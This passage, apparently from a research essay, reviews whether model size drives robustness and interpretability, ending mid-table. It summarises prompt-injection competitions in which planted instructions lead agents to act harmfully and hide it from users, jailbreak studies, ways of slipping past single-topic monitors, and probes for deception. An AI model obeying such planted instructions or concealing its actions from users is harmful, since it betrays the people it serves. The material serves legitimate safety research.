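Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped that assumption and assumed only that the inputs are bounded. A smooth function's outputs can then be more spread out, and the exponent in the counting argument no longer contains d. The bound becomes √(n/p), so a smooth fit might need only about one parameter per example.

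Wu and colleagues proved a second bound, n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions, which applies to networks of any size. With enough examples in a bounded region, some sit so close together that the function must be steep to fit conflicting labels. This only matters when n is enormous compared with d.

Peter studied an assumption in between, called exponential concentration, which allows more extreme outputs than isoperimetry does. The original bound survives if the network doesn't have too many parameters per example. With many more, it weakens to about n√d/p, and Peter found data for which this loss is real. For MNIST and a network with 1 million parameters, the bounds look like this, again leaving out constants and logarithms:

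| Assumption about the inputs | Bound | Value for MNIST | Parameters needed to bring it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 6.9 | 47 million |
| Exponential concentration, many parameters per example | n√d/p | 1.7 | 1.7 million |
| Bounded region only | √(n/p) | 0.2 | 60,000 |
| Bounded region only, network of any size | n^(1/d) | 1.0 | Size makes no difference |

The required size varies almost 800-fold depending on whether the data are assumed to satisfy isoperimetry, which is hard to check on real images. The case for needing 47 million parameters depends on that assumption, though the weaker bounds don't prove that 60,000 are enough.

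Other papers have extended the law to more kinds of network. Bubeck and Sellke's proof required a limit on the size of each parameter, and they showed that three-layer networks without this limit can violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved that the law holds for two-layer networks without the limit if their activation functions consist of straight segments, as many common ones do.

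von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, adapted the law to classifiers, for which the Lipschitz constant can be misleading. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes it ten times steeper without changing a single label. They instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Under isoperimetry, they again found that a robust fit needs about nd parameters, and in their experiments on MNIST and another small image dataset the average distance grew with width.

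### Why the law may not cover language models

The law applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level, and large language models probably don't. One reason is that they have far fewer parameters than training tokens. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter. The model in *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) has 314 billion parameters and was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, or 40 per parameter. Text is also very noisy, in the sense that many different words could follow "She opened the".

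To fit below the noise, a model would have to memorise much of this randomness. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Mellum 2 could store about 0.004 bits for each training token and Motif 3 about 0.09, while recording a coin flip takes 1 bit. These figures are extrapolations, because the estimate comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Both models could memorise some passages, but nowhere near all of their data.

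Peter proved that a model with too few parameters for its data almost certainly can't fit that data to below the noise level. In that case, the law doesn't limit how smooth the model can be. Because of the constants in the proof, the guarantee holds only when there are thousands of examples per parameter, so the estimate from Morris and colleagues is more informative for these two models.

Von Berg and colleagues disagree, believing that current language models have enough capacity to reach almost zero training error and that the law may help explain why they work well on new text. The numbers above make this hard to believe for the main stage of training, but it's more plausible for safety training, which uses far fewer examples.

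Even then, the law would cover only some attacks. Von Berg and colleagues note that a transformer's attention heads don't generally have a finite Lipschitz constant. Their version of the law avoids that problem, but it still measures robustness by how small an input change can alter the output. Someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt, so a model could be very smooth and still comply with it.

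## The case that training, design and effort matter more than size

Some researchers expect a model's robustness to depend less on its size than on how its developer trained it, what software surrounds it and how much work went into finding and fixing its weaknesses. Their evidence comes mainly from attacks on models that companies have already released, so it is much more relevant to brittleness than to opacity. But one could make a similar argument about opacity. Draye and colleagues, for example, got GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to use far fewer connections by changing their training but not their size.

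### How a pooled trend can mislead

The effect of size is hard to isolate by comparing released models because they also differ in other ways, a problem statisticians call confounding. A larger model has usually learned from more data, and its developer has probably spent more on making it safe, since flagship models attract the most users and the most attackers. If robustness rises with size across such models, the extra parameters may have contributed nothing.

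In the invented example below, two developers each release three models, and a tester attacks each model 1,000 times. Developer A does little safety training and developer B does a lot.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A-small | 2 billion | 20% |
| A-medium | 4 billion | 25% |
| A-large | 8 billion | 30% |
| B-small | 50 billion | 4% |
| B-medium | 100 billion | 6% |
| B-large | 200 billion | 8% |

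Growth makes both developers' models easier to break, so attacks succeed more often on the larger models in each family. But a chart of all six models would suggest the opposite, because B's models are much larger than A's and B's safety work keeps their average failure rate at 6%, compared with 25% for A's. With different numbers, pooling the families could just as easily make size look harmful when it actually helps.

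Comparing models within a family removes only some of the confounding, because a developer may also give its largest model the most data and testing.

### A prompt-injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The models acted as agents that used tools, edited code or operated a computer for a user. Contestants planted instructions in emails, web pages and code files. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, contestants had to get an agent sorting someone's email to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

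Contestants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying, and Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. However, contestants could see the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real attacker usually can't.

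Dziemian and colleagues compared these attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The Claude and GPT families had clearly lower rates than the rest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

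This is reasonable, but 13 models is a small sample. A correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the competition could have missed a moderate link. The results within the Claude family also fit the idea that bigger models are safer. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, which Anthropic sells as its small, medium and large models. Haiku was the only one of the three that reasoned before acting, but this probably doesn't explain its worse result, because reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2. Amazon's models fit that idea less well, because Nova 2 Lite was more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier, although the name "Lite" suggests a smaller model.

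Training a model to resist prompt injection didn't guarantee success either. Meta trained SecAlign-70B, one of the 13 models, specifically for this purpose, but it was still among the open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust.

They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see which ones transferred. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on other models too. Only 44 of the attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, but these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. By contrast, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. One attack template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

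Dziemian and colleagues suspect that widely transferable attacks exploit something basic about how developers train models to follow instructions. If so, good safety training removes the easy attacks and leaves a weakness that all these models share. That would make training the main influence on robustness, but it would also limit how much any one company can gain from more of the same training.

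### Agents at the command line

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of prompt injection. They gave 19 models the same 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and planted 56 kinds of malicious instruction in the files and messages the models would come across. With no added defences, the attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs, as judged by another model. The rate varied from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the Sonnet 4.6 figure is misleading because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early.

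Newer and more capable models weren't consistently safer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller and less capable model of the same generation. The later GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5, with a rate of 12.6%. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

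For some of the open models, the developers have published the number of parameters:

| Comparison | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3 billion: 29.9% | 8 billion: 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion: 18.7% | 27 billion: 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion: 20.9% | 32 billion: 25.7% |
| Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 | 4 billion: 10.4% | 32 billion: 25.7% |

In the last row, size is confounded with model generation. The smallest Qwen model was by far the most robust, but it also belongs to a newer generation, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. The two Llama models also come from different releases (3.2 and 3.1). Gemma and Qwen2.5 are therefore the cleanest comparisons, and they show opposite trends with size. The judge's scoring doesn't explain this disagreement, since a separate check for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file, ranked the models in each row in the same order as the judge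 did.

Changing the setup around a model made a bigger difference than changing its size. Nguyen and colleagues tried several defences with five models, on a set of tasks and attacks that had proved especially dangerous. Adding explicit warnings about planted instructions cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, without any change to the models. The gaps between sizes in the Gemma and Qwen2.5 rows are only about 5 points, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a rate that starts at 58% has more room to fall. The warnings also made some models less useful. Gemma 3 12B, for example, completed noticeably fewer of its users' tasks.

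The software through which a model acts seems to matter too. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 worked again. Part of this drop is probably luck, because attacks that succeed once often fail on a second try even when nothing has changed.

### When a newer version is easier to break

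Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. An uncensored AI model acted as the attacker, seeking help with 7,826 harmful requests. It used two kinds of jailbreak on all three models, either repeatedly rewriting a request in response to the model's replies or making a single persuasive appeal. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

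| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, as a share of all 15,652 attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Successes among answered attempts, repeated rewriting | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Successes among answered attempts, single appeal | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 was the hardest model to break, partly because it did not reply to almost half of the attempts. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was the easiest. Among answered attempts, repeated rewriting worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and slightly better on Fable 5.1. The models differed much more on the single appeal, which succeeded almost 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

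The size of this gap is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker could make any target look worse. But a stronger attacker wouldn't explain why rewriting attacks on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges' votes are required. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 is the weakest.

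Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of these models, so the study can't show how size affects robustness. It is better evidence that newer versions aren't always more robust, since Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than the older model.

### From minutes to hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises its attempts to find universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many kinds of harmful request. AISI found one in every system it tested, but some took much longer than others. On one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes and an attack that was already public to get answers to requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. On another, released six months later, this took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

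In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, whose team at AISI carries out these attacks, credits the improvement to companies' effort and investment, such as extra training and separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. When Davies started, people thought that smarter models might understand when someone was trying to trick them, but Davies hasn't seen evidence that this is the main reason for the gains.

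To support this, Davies showed data from an earlier attack competition, in which capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies acknowledged that more capable models tended to be a bit harder to attack, but the data contained nothing close to a 40-fold difference. Davies also called attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and whether a known trick works.

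In the most convincing comparison, Davies's team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Size and general capability can't explain a 30-fold difference within one model. AISI attributes such gaps partly to the use of monitoring models that check for only one kind of misuse, and partly to some topics being easier to block because they have few innocent uses.

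However, a monitor makes a system harder to misuse without making the main model less brittle. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can switch the monitors off and easily remove its trained refusals. AISI has seen much less progress with these models. A more capable main model can even make a system easier to attack if the monitor doesn't keep up, because an attacker may be able to write in a language or code that only the main model understands.

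Tests in 2026 also found large differences between companies' models. The research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the attacker could get this help from either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks under the same conditions.

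AISI's newer results suggest that even strong defences can still be broken. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the hours an expert needs to break a system will become a less useful measure of its safety.

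### The Go programs

An older result shows most clearly that capability alone doesn't produce robustness. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

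Amateur Go players can beat the attacker. It defeats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect until too late. Human experts learned to copy the strategy and beat several superhuman programs with it. Wang and colleagues chose Go because such a weakness seemed especially hard to find there. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had always trained against an opponent that was playing to win. The researchers concluded that capability alone doesn't make systems robust and that doing so will take dedicated effort.

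Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether dedicated effort would work. They studied three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues gave that attacker some further training, at 8% of the compute spent on the defence, and it won 92% of its games.
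- They then ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. A fresh attacker beat the final version in 81% of games, with less than 5% of its training compute.
- They also trained a program with a different architecture, a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. It lost to ring attacks too.

The defences helped somewhat. Attackers won less often when the defended programs searched further ahead. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily teach a novice to avoid. Since changing the architecture didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that only plays a copy of itself may never come across the positions that would expose its mistake.

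These experiments suggest that the kind of training matters a lot, but a determined effort still failed against a well-understood attack, which counts against part of the case. The experiments don't show whether a larger network would have done better, because neither team set out to compare networks of different sizes.

### Does effort need a capable model?

Someone who thinks size matters could accept nearly all of this but argue that effort works only because models have become capable enough to benefit from it. For example, one of OpenAI's methods teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before answering, which wouldn't help a model that can't understand the rules.

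If this is right, we should expect a weak overall link between capability and robustness. Suppose safety training lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 25% for a weak model and from 30% to 5% for a strong one. If few of the strong models in a survey had received the training, the survey would show little link between capability and robustness, even though the training works much better on strong models.

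Recent releases can't settle the question because effort and capability rise together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used new robustness training for Astra, but Astra was also the most capable model it had broadly released. To find out how much capability contributed, OpenAI would have to give Sol the same training.

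There is some evidence against the objection. When Nguyen and colleagues added warnings to their models' instructions, attacks succeeded least often (1.4% of the time) against Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. So at least one simple defence doesn't need a large model, although following a warning is easier than learning to resist attacks that nobody has described.

KataGo is also hard to reconcile with the objection, because it was already superhuman and had many chances to learn from the ring attack, but never learned a general defence. Perhaps the capability that matters is the ability to understand an explanation, which a novice Go player has and KataGo doesn't. Language models can understand explanations, so the same effort may improve their defences more than it improved KataGo's.

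## Are neurons, features and circuits harder to read in larger models?

Single neurons in larger image networks are about as readable as those in smaller ones. Larger language models have more neurons that are very clear, but also many more that are muddled, and describing these models' features takes a larger dictionary. The evidence on circuits is mixed.

Several of the best-known experiments date from 2023. Newer comparisons include models with up to about 72 billion parameters, far fewer than Motif 3's 314 billion. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed scalability as one of the field's open problems.

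### What people can tell from a single unit

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict what activates individual units in nine image networks, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. A unit is a neuron, or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. The researchers picked 767 units at random.

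Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. Random guesses would be right half the time. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed every quality check.

When the examples were real photographs, people got about 80% right for every network. More parameters didn't help, and neither did training on 400 million images instead of 1 million. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest and smallest of the nine, although most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. GoogLeNet was Olah's example of a readable network, so readability didn't keep rising in later models as Olah expected.

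Some participants saw synthetic images instead. A computer makes these by repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to raise the unit's activation, much as an attacker adjusts pixels to cause an error. For an ordinary network, this tends to produce meaningless patterns. The synthetic images were much more helpful for a ResNet-50 that resists adversarial attacks than for a normal ResNet-50, and only GoogLeNet did about as well as the resistant one. Photographs were still more helpful than synthetic images for every network.

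These results come from an easy version of the test, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole ImageNet dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two of the networks with less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had apparently learned what activates a unit most, but not much about how it responds to other images. A score of 80% therefore overstates how well people understand these units, in small networks as well as large ones.

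Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the test. They repeated it for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that activated the unit only moderately and so revealed almost nothing about it. Participants should have had to guess, but they got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, probably because they could still work out what the unit did not represent and rule out one of the photographs.

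The new baselines change the ranking. ResNet-50 scored 83% in the original study and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 is now 23 points above guessing and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above it. The original study could therefore have missed moderate differences between networks, although the correction doesn't show that size helps.

Colin and colleagues used a different test, on features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants saw where a feature was active in several images, then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to be active. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Among classifiers trained on labelled images, features from the small ViT-S scored 80.3 and those from ViT-B, whose layers are twice as wide, scored 86.0. People also agreed slightly more about what ViT-B's features meant, but their descriptions fitted the images equally well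 for both networks.

That is some evidence in favour of size, but it comes from only one pair of networks. Four general-purpose models about the same size as ViT-B scored between 71.0 and 79.7, so differences in training mattered at least as much as doubling the width. Across all six models, capability didn't predict readability. Features were easier to understand when they were active in a small part of the image, although six models are too few to establish a general rule.

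### Clear and muddled neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect over 100 properties of text, such as being in French, and limited how many neurons each probe could use. If a probe does well with a single neuron, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that property, whereas if the probe needs dozens, the model spreads the property across many neurons.

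On average, larger models used fewer neurons per property, but the trend varied:

- Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated. Some of these properties had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models.
- Parts of speech and compound words, such as "social security", looked much the same at every size.
- A few simple properties became more spread out. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting on the internet.

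A probe for "capitals" would therefore do worse on the larger model, even if each new neuron were easier to understand. This makes it hard to compare models using a fixed list of properties.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that respond to French and switched them off one at a time. Losing one such neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons, and the increase in error was 40 times smaller, so the neuron's importance fell roughly in line with its share of the network. Someone may fully understand a French neuron in a large model but have explained much less of how the model handles French than they would have in a small one.

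Another early result was more discouraging. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe neurons from examples of the text that activated them. A model then predicted each neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and better predictions gave the description a higher score. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, scores rise slowly as the model writing the descriptions gets larger, but they "plummet" as the model under study gets larger.

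The drop may have occurred because neurons in larger models respond to more unrelated things, or because they respond to subtler things that GPT-4 couldn't put into words. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, so some of the drop may come from the explainer. Much stronger explainers now exist, so the 2023 scores are not a good measure of how hard these neurons are to explain today.

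### More readable neurons, but a smaller share

The newest evidence suggests that both the encouraging and the discouraging results could be right. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They ran the same text or images through two separately trained models and looked for pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match, which they call Rosetta neurons. A neuron found in several models probably tracks something real in the data rather than a quirk of one training run.

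Larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but the number grows more slowly than the model, roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to about 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. Over that range, the number of Rosetta neurons grows 7- to 15-fold, so their share of the network falls to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest model. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the matching method doesn't produce the trend by itself.

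The two groups of neurons also differ more in larger models. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a neuron pushes the output towards a few particular tokens or weakly affects many. Rosetta neurons were more selective in larger models, while the rest stayed unselective. For image models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron had one thing in common. In larger models, Rosetta neurons passed this test more often and the others passed it less often.

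Some Rosetta neurons are very precise. Dravid and colleagues used one Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, and it scored 0.98 out of a perfect 1. Another neuron in the same model also responded to JavaScript but had no match in other models, and it scored only 0.09.

To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as having a limited budget for keeping features separate. They rank the features from most to least useful, and assume that the usefulness of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Each feature gets an amount of separation s, and its benefit grows as log(1 + s), so making a clear feature even clearer helps less and less. The total separation the network can afford is proportional to its number of neurons, N. The best way to spend the budget is then

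s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for every feature up to a cutoff rank r₀, and nothing for the rest, which stay in superposition. Adding up s over all the features gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. Since this has to match a budget proportional to N, the number of clear features grows as N^(1/β). An observed power of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. As the budget grows, some of it goes to new features, but a lot goes to features that were already clear, which explains why the Rosetta neurons become more selective.

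The model assumes that a network always has more features than neurons, however large it gets. People who expect superposition to persist already believe something close to this, so the derivation isn't separate evidence for their view. The measurements are separate evidence, but they are indirect. There is no agreed test of whether a neuron has a single meaning, and a neuron could track something clear but broad, such as formal writing, without favouring a few tokens.

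If these results hold up, the average neuron may well be harder to read in a larger model even though the best ones are easier. One commenter suggested something similar about Olah's curve, that people could explain more of a larger model in total but a smaller share of it. Width alone doesn't seem to make neurons much harder to read. In the test models of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), widening an ordinary network raised its neurons' readability from 0.565 to 0.667 (0.5 is chance), while letting only a few neurons fire at once raised it to 0.866.

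### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Single neurons may be the wrong units to study if models store features as directions across many neurons. Bills and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023 when they searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

Sparse autoencoders look for such directions systematically, and Gao and colleagues measured how their error changes with the size of the dictionary. For GPT-4, they fitted a formula that depends on the number of entries in the dictionary, n, and on how many of them may be active at once. With 32 active entries, it works out to

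error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

where an error of 1 is what you would get by always guessing the average activation. A dictionary of 16 million entries has an error of about 0.30. Making the dictionary ten times larger shrinks the second term by about 31%, and halving that term takes a dictionary about 70 times larger. The first term, 0.20, never goes away. Gao and colleagues suspect that some of what remains is noise or a kind of structure that this method can't capture.

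Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the amount grows as about n^0.65, where n is the size of the dictionary. The compute per token also grows with n, so a dictionary ten times larger takes roughly 45 times as much compute to train fully.

Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the best direct evidence that larger models take more effort to explain in full. But Gao and colleagues allowed 32 active entries per token for every model. A larger model may well use more features at once, in which case this limit would make it look harder to explain than it is.

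The figures for how much of GPT-4's performance survived reconstruction cover a single model, so they can't show a trend with size. However, the method seems to be improving. Only about 12 million of the 34 million entries in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were ever active. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 was half the size, but 93% of its entries, or about 15 million, were active.

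They also found that larger dictionaries generally produce better features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such results show a tool improving when researchers enlarge it, while the model they study stays the same. The finding is therefore not evidence that larger models are more readable.

### Why a deception detector might work better on larger models

Researchers often need to answer only one question about a model, such as whether it is being deceptive, rather than find every feature. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to try to detect deception in six models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model exam questions and had it argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. They then tested whether a probe could distinguish the two kinds of argument using the model's activations at the end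 of each one.

Probes on the smallest models did no better than chance. They were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with at least 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in reasoning.

One interpretation is that larger models represent deception more clearly, which makes them less opaque in a way that matters a lot for safety. Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected as models scale, but this result suggests the opposite, at least when models are asked to deceive.

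The other interpretation is that the small models weren't deceiving anyone. A model that doesn't know the right answer can argue for a wrong one without representing it as false, so the probe has nothing to detect. There is some evidence for this. A judge classed only 66.5% of the responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

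Mislabelled arguments alone probably can't explain the result, though. If there were equal numbers of arguments labelled honest and deceptive, and a third of the deceptive labels were wrong but all the honest ones were right, a perfect detector would still agree with about 83% of the labels, far above chance. Boxo and colleagues also filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions. More likely, the small models wrote passable arguments for wrong answers without knowing the answers were wrong. Running the probes only on questions that each model answers correctly when asked directly could test this.

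Even where the probes worked, they didn't show where deception is located. Boxo and colleagues removed the direction that a probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for the one with 14 billion. Deception was easier to detect in the larger model but would be harder to switch off. Wider layers have room for more directions, which could account for some of the difference in the number of rounds.

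*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) makes a better attempt to separate readability from knowledge. The researchers trained adapters, small add-ons that let a model describe its own activations in words, for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They then checked whether the descriptions identified the right topic. As a baseline, they asked each model to describe the same topics directly without naming them. Baseline performance levelled off at a middle model size, but the descriptions of activations kept improving, so better knowledge of the topics can't fully explain the gains.

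However, this setup uses the same model to produce the activations and to read them, so increasing its size can affect both. Larger models might have clearer activations, or they might just be better at describing them. The difference may not matter much to a developer who wants a working monitor, but it does matter when asking whether size itself makes a model less opaque.

### Tracing a circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

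Half of DeepMind's work on Chinchilla went well, although Hendrycks and Hiscott count it among the field's disappointments. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Until then, researchers had mostly traced circuits in far smaller models, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a six-hundredth of Chinchilla's size.

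Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 blocks of neurons. Each adds something to the model's final scores for A, B, C and D, so researchers could calculate its direct contribution. Just 45 of these 5,200 components, less than 1%, supplied 80% of the contributions in favour of the right letter. The researchers then ran the model on one question but replaced the activations of these 45 components with those from another question. The model mostly chose the letter that was right for the other question, which suggests that these components largely determine its answer.

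Lieberum and colleagues could also describe roughly how the heads work together. Some heads move information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Others, which they call correct letter heads, use it to find the matching letter and copy that letter to the output. Each correct letter head needs only three dimensions of its internal space to select which letter to attend to, and these seemed to encode something like "the second item in a list".

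This explanation only partly held up when they tested it on altered questions. When random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D as labels, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. If the heads used only position in the list, the change of letters shouldn't have mattered, so they apparently also use the identity of the familiar letters. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly.

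So the methods for finding the important components worked on a large model, but the explanation of what those components compute was only partly right. We can't tell whether the model's size caused this, because there was no smaller circuit to compare. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. This is a general problem for research on the circuits of large models, because small models often lack the abilities that make large ones interesting.

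### Does attention design matter more than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks that small models can mostly do. Venkatesh cites a 2025 Anthropic study that found denser circuits in larger language models, but argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than size.

An attention head compares a query, which encodes what to look for, with a key for each earlier token. It then copies information, called a value, from the tokens that match. Each head in Pythia has its own keys and values, but in Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share one set. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory, and many leading models now use it or something similar.

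Venkatesh took three models from each family and switched off heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on one of three tasks had fallen by 80%. The first task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". The second was to complete a random pair of tokens that the model had seen earlier. The third was to recall simple facts, either all those the model knew or only those every model in the family knew. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to switch off. The totals come from the number of layers and heads in each model.

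| Model | Total heads | Names | Repeated pairs | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
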